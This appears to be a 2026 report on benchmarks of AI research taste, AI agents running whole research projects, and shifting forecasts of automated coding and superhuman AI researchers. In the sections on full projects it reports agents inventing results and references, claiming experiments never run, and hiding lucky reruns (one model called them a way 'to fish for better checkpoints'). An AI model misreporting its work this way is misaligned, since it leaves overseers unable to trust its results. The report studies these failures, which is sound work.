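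For a similar reason, AI's level on TasteVal may overstate its research taste. In the AI Futures Model, the median researcher at an AI company has a taste of 1, and Lifland's latest estimate puts the best in a thousand at 4. If TasteVal's experts were typical of those researchers, the best of three would have a taste of about 1.5. Opus 5.5, at 2.3 times that, would have a taste of about 3.4, and AI would pass 4 in less than a month at the recent rate of progress. That would mean AI has almost met the taste requirement for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Yet people at OpenAI were still setting the research priorities in September 2026. Companies may be slow to hand over those decisions, but more likely TasteVal covers the part of taste that AI is best at.

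The benchmark's conditions are favourable to AI. Scoring a submission usually takes less than ten minutes, and the Researcher always has a reliable measure of its progress. Researchers at a leading company often have to devise that measure themselves. To imitate this, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the tasks, and the multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The much weaker Opus 4.5 lost a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither fall was statistically significant, and the comparison with the experts is unfair to the models because the experts knew the rule. Still, a loss of about half is large compared with the lead most of the best models have over the experts.

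Other features of the test put AI at a disadvantage. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the chip, while a human attempt cost $9,123. With equal spending, the AI systems would probably have done even better. Jaffe and Sherburn also made little effort to find the set-up in which each model does best.

In a second calculation, Jaffe and Sherburn applied their trend to an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, which estimates when improvements in AI software can sustain themselves. If AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, progress becomes self-sustaining over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for a key parameter. If a third of the money still goes to human researchers, this happens only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Between automated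 coding and SAR, a company would still be paying people for their judgement, so the case with human researchers is the relevant one.

### Choosing the question

Every TasteVal task started with a problem that someone else had chosen. In *TastyBench*, a December 2025 benchmark, Parv Mahajan and colleagues call choosing a worthwhile problem "strategic taste" and designing and interpreting experiments "tactical taste."

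*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compares research ideas from AI models with a human expert's, though in political science. The expert is Jim Snyder, a political economist who supervised Hall. In the test, called SnyderBench, 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, each proposed 15 studies of cause and effect in American politics after seeing summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste. Doctoral students and AI graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's published papers, without knowing which were which.

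The graders decided which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which study would teach them more about something important. GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Early models tended to compare states with and without a policy, which cannot separate the policy's effect from other differences between the states. From January 2026, nearly all the leading models beat Snyder's published designs, often by finding natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule decides who is affected. Graders still rated the AI proposals substantially lower on the importance of the question.

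Two problems somewhat weaken the result on design. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, and methods have improved since. Also, nobody carried out the AI proposals, and a design that looks convincing on paper can fail when the data turn out to be missing or unreliable. Neither problem would explain why the same proposals did worse on the importance of their questions.

The graders' judgements of importance are also problematic because the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that the quality of a political question may not be well defined, or that people may value a question partly because a person asked it. In either case, it is unclear what an AI would have to do to improve.

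AI research is different in this respect because the value of a question often becomes measurable eventually. If an idea halves the cost of training a model, researchers can see that, whatever they thought of it at first. But they have to choose which ideas to pursue before they know the results. Experienced researchers agree to some extent about proposals in advance, at least in AI safety. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) estimated human agreement at 77% and found that Fable 5 matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time.

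### Testing taste against what happened next

*TastyBench* tests models' judgment of research ideas against later citations instead of graders' opinions. Models read the core ideas, without the results, of 38 papers from early 2024 about training language models to reason, and chose the more promising project in each pair. Mahajan and colleagues compared the resulting ranking with how quickly the papers had gathered citations in their first 15 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did about equally badly.

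This is weak evidence that AI lacks strategic taste. Human researchers did not attempt the same task and might have done just as badly. Citations also depend on the authors' fame and on how much compute they had. All the papers had been published, so the test hardly covers recognising an idea that will fail. All three models came out before the acceleration that TasteVal found.

The *IdeaTaste* benchmark (2026) had six models read the literature of four research areas as it stood in 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals. It then compared these with what researchers in those areas published in 2026. The models reached about 26% of the human level in matching the literature that researchers cited, and 18% in matching their ideas. They often chose the same tasks and methods as the researchers, but rarely the same concrete approaches.

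SnyderBench found that AI was better at the details of a study than at its overall aim, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, because the tests score different things. A broad direction has many possible approaches, so matching the direction is easier than matching the approach. *IdeaTaste* would also count a better approach as a miss if no researcher had tried it. It therefore shows that AI proposals differ from human research, but not that they are worse.

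*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) found that language models produced a much narrower range of ideas than human researchers who started from the same earlier papers. Even if each proposal were good, a company that replaced its researchers with thousands of copies of one model could explore fewer directions than before, despite running more experiments.

### Choosing among its own ideas

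A model can also choose badly among good ideas. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and asked them to propose five small experiments at a time. The models predicted the outcome of each experiment and ranked each set of five from most to least worth pursuing. A separate agent then tried to run all 415 experiments, regardless of rank, and three AI auditors judged the results.

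The auditors and novelty judges found 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. Reviewers thought 73 of these went beyond the original paper in a way few researchers would have suggested. Most of the experiments built on the paper or checked one of its claims, and only 5% opened a new direction. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed about two thirds of the 73, so some current models propose such experiments considerably more often than others.

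The experiment that a model ranked first was the one the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment that the model had written down first matched the auditors' top choice about as often. Models tended to write down their most obvious ideas first and then rank them in roughly the same order. A fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and descriptions of the five experiments, predicted the outcomes about as accurately as the copy that had done the reading and designed the experiments.

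Kanke used no human judges or human baseline, so people might also gain little from ranking their ideas. The models also knew that every experiment would run, so a bad ranking wasted nothing. Within those limits, the study suggests a weakness that TasteVal could miss. A model can keep proposing sensible experiments on a fixed problem, and learn from each score, but still be unable to tell which of several new ideas most merits a company's limited compute.

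The evidence that AI systems lag is therefore strongest for decisions made before a problem is well defined: finding an important question, departing from the obvious next step and deciding which idea to back. In interpreting results, they lag most clearly at a narrower task, telling real improvements from chance. None of these tests compares current models with AI researchers at choosing problems and then measures how the choices turn out. Kanke proposes a test close to this, in which agents and people would each get the same research budget to divide among their own ideas and could change their plans after the first results.

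## What happens when AI systems carry out whole research projects?

TasteVal separates taste from coding, but a researcher needs both to finish a project. In 2026 several groups gave AI agents a research question and left them to find ideas, write the code, run the experiments and report the results. The agents managed most of the engineering but did not produce research that experts considered good enough. This roughly matches the forecasts, although some failures had little to do with taste and agents still struggle with some kinds of code.

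### Inventing a training method

InnovationEval tests whether AI can make a discovery as useful as a recent one by human researchers. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) explain that Epoch AI told agents to invent a post-training method, a way to improve a model after its initial training on text. The human discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, which cost thousands of dollars, to beat a strong existing method.

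Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement over the existing method, and Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. If the existing method scored 60 and SDPO scored 70, Sol's method would have scored 61.5. By a more generous count, Sol achieved 35%, but its method made training much slower, and some of the apparent gain came from repeating runs until one scored well. Even the small real improvement seems to have come from older methods available to Sol.

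SDPO is a demanding comparison because Epoch AI chose a published success. Many human researchers with the same 3,000 GPU-hours would also fail to invent something as good. The scores therefore measure how far the models fell short of a good paper, not how they compare with a typical researcher.

### Answering an unpublished question

Many research questions don't come with a score to improve. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper. One or more of the paper's authors then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

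One question was about personas, the characters a language model can take on, and how to control them. The other was how to build a detector that warns when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra credits for chips and full web access.

The reviewers gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They were impressed by the literature reviews, though, and said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

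The agents also did all the engineering, except that people had to fix a bug in OpenClaw, the software that connected the model to its tools. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, an agent found and fixed the fault. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed 12 collaborators beforehand. The collaborators' median estimate of the chance of acceptance was 30%, so the rejections were no surprise, but 9 of the 11 who predicted how the agents would fail expected them to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

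That pessimism would have been reasonable in 2025, when agents completed only 0.5% of the experiments in *EXP-Bench*, a benchmark of 461 tasks from 51 AI papers.

Two projects are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the researchers who ran the study were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. But neither rejection was close, and the reviewers gave specific reasons.

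### Why the reviewers rejected the papers

Both agents drew big conclusions from small experiments. The persona agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. The first gave a promising result, so the agent dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The detector agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap".

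Small experiments often miss real effects. If all six approaches had worked, but experiments of that size detected a working approach only 30% of the time, the agent would still have rejected about four of them. A large part of research taste is knowing when a negative result is convincing and when it calls for a bigger experiment.

The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. But it mixed these with minor complaints, and the agents gave them all about equal weight. They mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed a better experiment or a new approach. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, noticed that each time the agent gave up a hypothesis, it moved on to a more limited and duller one.

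Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, companies could use them to train better AI researchers. This would weaken one of the main reasons for expecting research taste to be automated after coding, which is that no program can score it. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a reason for doubt in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*. They tested the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, one of the tools the persona and detector agents had used, on 200 human submissions to ICLR, another AI conference. They judged from its reviews that it would have accepted 76% of the papers ICLR accepted, but also 52% of those ICLR rejected. A model trained to score well with such a reviewer might learn mainly to write papers that sound good.

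### Papers that look better than they are

Zhang and colleagues asked three AI agents to write papers in 13 areas of computer science, with three attempts at each. The 117 papers cost about $9 each. When the Stanford AI reviewer was given only the text, Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45 out of 10, slightly above the 5.42 for human submissions to ICLR. Scores dropped when other AI reviewers could also inspect the code and logs. None of the papers reached the standard of a top conference.

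Zhang and colleagues then checked the papers against the agents' files. The table shows the share of each agent's 39 papers with each fault.

| Agent | Results or methods that don't match the files | False references | Too little evidence | Planned work missing or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 5% | 8% | 41% | 21% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 31% | 36% | 26% | 18% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 77% | 72% | 82% | 33% |

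Codex made few false claims, but its research was often poor because it presented its work as a pilot study and stopped there. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, about 13 per attempt, but reported results for some comparisons it had never run. Claude Code occasionally made up results when its experiments failed.

Misreporting has continued in newer models. In InnovationEval, Sol and Fable 5 repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the typical score, even if the method has no effect. Transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's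 left them out.

Kirgis and colleagues found no similar misreporting in the final papers. Subordinate agents made up or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent, which was told to double-check their work, caught every case. The different goals may also have mattered, since luck could raise scores in InnovationEval, while the persona and detector agents had to convince reviewers of a whole paper.

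These are failures of honesty, and better taste or coding would not necessarily fix them. They still make an AI researcher less valuable to a company because, as Owen and Bye point out, AI saves people much less time if they have to check every result.

### Whether the agents could have done better

A poor result can also mean that the testers did not bring out the model's full ability. The persona and detector agents each spent less than half of their $3,000 budget. One of them declared its project finished hours before the deadline, even though its latest review was another rejection.

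The budget was also small by the standards of a leading company. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day.

Extended reasoning did help. In trial runs without it, Opus 4.8 only skimmed the literature and wrote papers too poor to send to the reviewers. A bug in OpenClaw may also have held the agents back, since it wiped some of their working memory 14 times in the detector project and five times in the persona project.

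To check this, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own software for running agents. Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. It found a dataset with real changes over time or place, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied mainly on artificial ones. But its experiments were still too small, and its paper contributed nothing new.

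More computing power did not help in the study by Zhang and colleagues either. They had Codex redo its work in eight of the research areas on faster chips, and its average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26.

Kirgis and colleagues say they could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If the same limits applied in InnovationEval, Fable 5's failure there may understate what the underlying model can do.

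### Where the engineering still fails

Engineering looks almost solved in the persona and detector projects but not in InnovationEval. Before Epoch AI finished its study, companies released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. These models only had to make the method work, not invent it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from, but it fell short of the published result. Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO and gave up after several bad experiments. Owen and Bye gave the older Fable 5 the paper's text, and it did not match the published result either.

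Fable 5.1 gave up on an idea that other researchers had shown to work. Either its code was faulty or it gave up too soon. One of Owen's interviewees had raised the same problem in 2024.

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which estimated how often agents completed, without human help, the everyday tasks that its researchers gave them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a trained model for its users.

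Agents did far better at monitoring, which is implementation work that takes a little research judgement, than at writing serving code, which is nearly pure engineering and has to be fast and reliable across many chips. Some coding may therefore be among the last things AI learns, so the claim that it masters coding first and taste later is too simple. This fits the ratings from Owen's interviews, in which monitoring was among the easier tasks to automate but large-scale efficiency work was not.

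This affects when the automated coder (AC) milestone will be reached, because a company would be unlikely to choose to lose its engineers while agents fail at most of the code its products run on. If that code stays difficult for agents, AC will come later, when AI's research taste is better, so the interval between automating coding and automating research taste will be shorter.

But the 25% figure does not show that coding is behind taste. Researchers decide what to delegate, and they may have given agents especially hard serving tasks. The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so the overall improvement may partly reflect better choices about what to delegate. There is also no comparable success rate for choosing research directions.

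According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI examined. They said Codex had helped produce key insights about the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released in November. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

OpenAI also asked 101 people a question that resembles the layoff test for AC. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team for three months of access to the best agents. To meet the AC test, a company would have to be willing to give up all its software engineers, though the survey asked about whole teams, not just coders.

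### Sorting the failures

No study measured how much each cause contributed, but the failures can be sorted roughly.

| Failure | Likely cause | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting or rejecting ideas after small tests | Taste | The agents misjudged how much time and money they had |
| Polishing a failing project instead of starting again | Taste | The instructions required a paper, so the agents could not report that they had failed |
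| Failing to match SDPO despite knowing the method | Implementation | Poor interpretation of early failures |
| Leaving out planned experiments | Implementation | Poor taste in planning more than the budget allowed |
| Inventing results or hiding lucky reruns | Honesty | Confusion about what the task allowed |
| Leaving most of the budget unspent | Too little effort drawn out of the model | Poor taste in judging the work good enough |
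| Forgetting page limits and other instructions | Too little effort drawn out of the model | A general weakness on long projects |

A lack of research taste is the most common explanation for the two rejected papers, and it could also explain several failures attributed to other causes. One is stopping early, which a program that tells the agent to continue may be enough to fix. The repeat of the detector project had such a program, but the agent's extra work did not fix the weak experiments. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the underlying problem is creativity, judgement or an inability to abandon an early conclusion.

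The implementation failures are fewer but harder to reconcile with the forecasts. A model that knows how a method works but cannot reproduce its results is probably not close to replacing a company's engineers. But people also have trouble reproducing published work, and SDPO is only one method.

### How a model can beat experts on TasteVal and fail here

Part of the explanation is that the studies used different models. Opus 4.8, which wrote the persona and detector papers, scored slightly below the human experts on TasteVal. But GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 scored above the experts, and both still failed to match SDPO even though their training data probably covered the method.

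TasteVal supplies the problem and a reliable score, whereas the persona and detector agents had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question, and they chose badly. InnovationEval also supplied a clear goal, but it required a new method, while the TasteVal experts mostly combined known ones. Models in InnovationEval also had to match a finished research paper, but on TasteVal they had to beat an expert with the same computing budget.

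Chance also matters more in a whole project. Rarely checking whether an improvement is real does little to lower a model's score on TasteVal, but in InnovationEval it could make a useless method look successful.

A whole project also succeeds only if every part of it does. Suppose a project needs a good question, a fair test, working code, a correct reading of the results and an honest report, and an agent gets each right 80% of the time. If the five are independent, the agent gets all of them right in 0.8^5, or 33%, of projects. Choosing the test perfectly would raise this to only 41%. An AI could therefore improve quickly on TasteVal for some time without producing many good papers.

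The same arithmetic means that success on whole projects could rise suddenly. If the success rate on each of the five parts rose from 80% to 95%, the share of successful projects would rise from 33% to 77%. A company may also not need complete projects of this kind. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of raising well-defined scores, which agents already do well.

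## How have the forecasts changed since April 2025?

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts of automated coding several years later, then moved them earlier in each of its next three updates. By November 2026, its members expected a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027, the same year as in the AI 2027 story.

| Published | Forecaster | Coding milestone | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|
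| April 2025 | AI 2027 story | March 2027 (SC) | August 2027 (old definition) |
| April 2025 | Lifland | 2030 (SC) | |
| April 2025 | FutureSearch | 2033 (SC) | |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Late 2029 (AC) | |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 (AC) | |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | About May 2028 (AC, simplest method) | End of 2028 (new definition) |
| August 2026 | Halstead | 60% chance by January 2030 (AC) | |
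| November 2026 | Kokotajlo, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues | | Likely in 2027 (new definition) |

The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* put the intelligence explosion in 2027, earlier than its authors' median forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time the scenario came out, and his co-authors' medians were later still. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Comparing the scenario's dates with later medians therefore exaggerates how much the forecasters changed their minds.

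Since August 2026, the forecasts have explicitly assumed that AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it. Lifland and colleagues admit that before then, the group's documents implied that the forecasts allowed for such delays, but some members had assumed there would be none.

### Why the dates moved later and then earlier

When the project replaced its model in December 2025, it reported that the new one put automated coding three to five years later than the old one. Much of the difference came from one assumption, about how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The old model included a substantial early speedup, which brought the coding milestone closer, and the new model included a much smaller one.

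By April 2026, Kokotajlo had brought forward his median date for the automated coder (AC) by about a year and a half, and Lifland had brought his forward by a similar amount. The AI Futures Project attributed the changes partly to three new models that had continued the fast trend in METR's time horizons, and to an improved version of the measurements that METR had published. Kokotajlo now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5.

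He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, cutting the requirement to a third brings AC forward by about six months. So perhaps a third of the revision came from his new view of what an AC requires, and most of the rest came from faster progress.

### Grading AI 2027

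The group also compared actual progress with the pace of its AI 2027 scenario. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on the quantities they had predicted was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The figure depended on how they averaged the predictions. Grouping them by category gave 58% to 66%, while treating each one separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By August the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, though the group had dropped some of the older predictions from the comparison.

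Slower progress lengthens every stage of the forecast, including the stages after coding is automated. AI 2027 has AI go from full coding automation to superintelligence within the year 2027. At 65% of that pace, those 12 months become about 18, which Lifland and Kokotajlo place between late 2027 and mid-2029. Before counting any help from AI, they expected the real delay to be longer because growth in training compute and in the number of researchers would slow. At 75% of the pace, AC would arrive in mid-2027.

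Some of the story's predictions have been further off than others. China's government was supposed to have merged the country's AI projects into one by mid-2026 but had not, and survey results on how much the public cares about AI had barely changed. Of the technical measures, the speed-up from AI was the furthest behind, partly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025.

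Technology writer Ramez Naam thinks AI 2027 is much further off than these grades suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released on the work their staff give to AI. The tasks AI 2027 had predicted AI would complete by now with an 80% success rate were more than 110 times as long as those it completed at either company. If task length doubles every four months, that is a lag of more than two years. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 implies.

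Part of this difference comes from comparing two kinds of task. AI 2027 extrapolated a trend in tidy tasks that a computer can score, while employees give AI messy tasks, and probably harder ones as the models improve. But AC requires AI to do the messy work, since a company can't do without its engineers just because AI does well on benchmarks. Naam's comparison is therefore a good reason to expect AC later than the time-horizon trend implies. It is less relevant to how long SAR would take after that.

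### Extrapolating coding uplift

From August 2026 the AI Futures Project preferred to extrapolate coding uplift instead of time horizons. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the forecasters track uplift minus 1 and assume that this quantity grows exponentially. The simplest version needs three numbers, and Kokotajlo's medians were:

- Uplift at the time of writing: 2
- Time for (uplift − 1) to double: 5 months
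- Uplift when AC arrives: 20

Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19) = 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts AC in May 2028.

All three inputs are uncertain. For current uplift, Kokotajlo had a METR experiment that found between 1.04 and 1.2, and an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff that averaged 4. METR thought its estimate was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate. In their surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so (uplift − 1) doubled every two months. After adjusting for one model that was unusually far ahead of the trend, the group estimated a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

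The next table changes one of his inputs at a time.

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Months to AC | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Current uplift is 4 (Anthropic's survey) | 13 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift is 1.2 (top of METR's range) | 33 | May 2029 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| AC needs an uplift of 32 (the full model's median) | 25 | September 2028 |

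The new method is less sensitive than the old one to the definition of AC. Raising the target from 20 to 32 delays the forecast by less than four months, whereas forecasters' earlier guesses at the necessary time horizon ranged from a month and a half to ten years. The present situation is now a larger source of uncertainty than the definition.

Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and AI companies' revenue, gave him nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. This agreement deserves limited weight because he chose the inputs to all three. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but they acknowledge they may have leaned towards their existing views. Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before settling his own uplift inputs.

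Halstead raised a different problem, that AC might not arrive until AI becomes more honest and better at judging evidence, since shortcomings in these areas already limit how much engineers can hand over. If those qualities improve more slowly than technical skill, growth in uplift will slow before uplift reaches 20.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The largest revision followed a single METR investigation into how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The investigation ran from August to October 2026, with staff equal to about two and a half full-time people. METR saw internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

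Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

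Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested this may be because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the recent growth look faster than it was. Its other explanation was that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison misleading.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the first jump in late 2025.

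Outsiders cannot check most of this reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that the redactions mattered. It also cautions that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

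The key question for these forecasts is whether human judgement was limiting Anthropic's progress. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress accelerating further over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so the public cannot see how METR weighed a shortage of good research decisions against, for example, a shortage of chips. The benchmark index does not show whether judgement was the limit either, because better coding and better taste could both raise it. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers.

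### How much faster are the researchers?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a doubling of progress implies a much larger speed-up for the people doing the research.

The first concerns training compute. Suppose better software and more training compute each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four while compute still contributes one, software must contribute three, so it has to improve about three times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

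Second, researchers need chips to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, research output grows as the square root of labour when compute stays on its old path. Making software improve two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times the labour. Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates the total at tenfold. Anthropic's employees had independently reported a speed-up of about twelvefold in informal polls.

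A figure that high would mean that AI was already helping with research decisions. By Amdahl's law, if a tenth of researchers' work goes no faster than before, their total speed-up cannot exceed tenfold. Unless AI had also shortened the time they spend deciding what to try and interpreting results, all of it would have to fit within that tenth. Cotra accepts this implication and describes the researchers as doing everything ten times faster, including thinking and reading.

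Karthik Tadepalli at first explained and largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. This assumes that research output grows as the square root of the number of researchers, so that working seven times as fast is worth having 49 times the staff. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to the trade.

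In OpenAI's survey, the median respondent would give up only 40% of their team to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same rule, this implies a speed-up of √(1/0.6), or about 1.3 times. In Ryan Greenblatt's model, which Tadepalli uses, a speed-up of this size makes overall progress 10% to 12% faster, far less than a doubling.

OpenAI's answers measure the gain since GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, rather than the gain over having no AI. This is close to the right comparison for explaining an acceleration that began in October 2025. But the two companies may differ, and people are probably reluctant to trade away their colleagues and equally eager to report that they work twelve times faster, so the true figure could easily be far from both 1.3 and 12.

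Tadepalli's other explanation is experiment compute, the chips that researchers use to test ideas. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but not experiment compute, and it would make sense for a company to give more of it to researchers who had become more productive. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend speeds up progress by a factor of 1.24. Combined with the factor of 1.12 from labour, this gives about 1.4. That is well below METR's central estimate but within its plausible range, and it matches METR's result when other companies' models were included.

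### The November forecasts

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project published new forecasts. Lifland and colleagues calculated that if AI caused 80% of a doubling, measured on a logarithmic scale, it was making overall progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). In the AI 2027 scenario, progress did not speed up that much until five months later. In August, the speed-up from AI had been the technical measure furthest behind the scenario, so either the speed-up grew extraordinarily fast in three months or at least one of the estimates was badly wrong.

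The news also undercut the reasoning behind the December 2025 revision. That model's dates were later largely because it projected that AI would help researchers less before coding was fully automated. Even in Kokotajlo's August version, the most aggressive of the three, an acceleration of 1.7 by November had a less than 4% chance.

The group then estimated when SAR would arrive in several ways.

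| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated keeps rising | Late 2027 |
| Employees' self-reported speed-up keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Each point on the capabilities index keeps adding more speed-up than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving AI | Some time in 2027 |
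| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The first method is the most direct attempt to forecast taste. In a rough example using numbers from the December model, an AI with the taste of a median researcher would need about 2.1 years to match the best researcher if progress continued at the old pace. If progress is now twice as fast and gets no faster, it would need about one year, so an AI that had median taste in September 2026 would match the best researcher in September 2027.

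The last method gives an earlier date because it also lets progress accelerate. The forecasters kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In the median simulation they kept, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, SAR came later, because the simulations that met both conditions had slower growth between the two dates.

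Nobody measured AI's taste at Anthropic, so this estimate is an inference. The model has few ways to produce so much acceleration so early, so the runs that pass the filter are mostly those in which AI is very good at research. If part of the acceleration came from extra chips for experiments, this method would still attribute it to AI. The result fits TasteVal, on which the best models had overtaken human experts. It is harder to reconcile with the two research papers that reviewers had rejected, although an older model wrote those.

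The six methods are less independent than they look, because most of them depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about itself. An error in either would move several dates at once. The forecasters name METR's report as the biggest influence on their new views. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warn that the modelling may contain mistakes, though probably none that would overturn the main conclusions.

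### What happens to the interval

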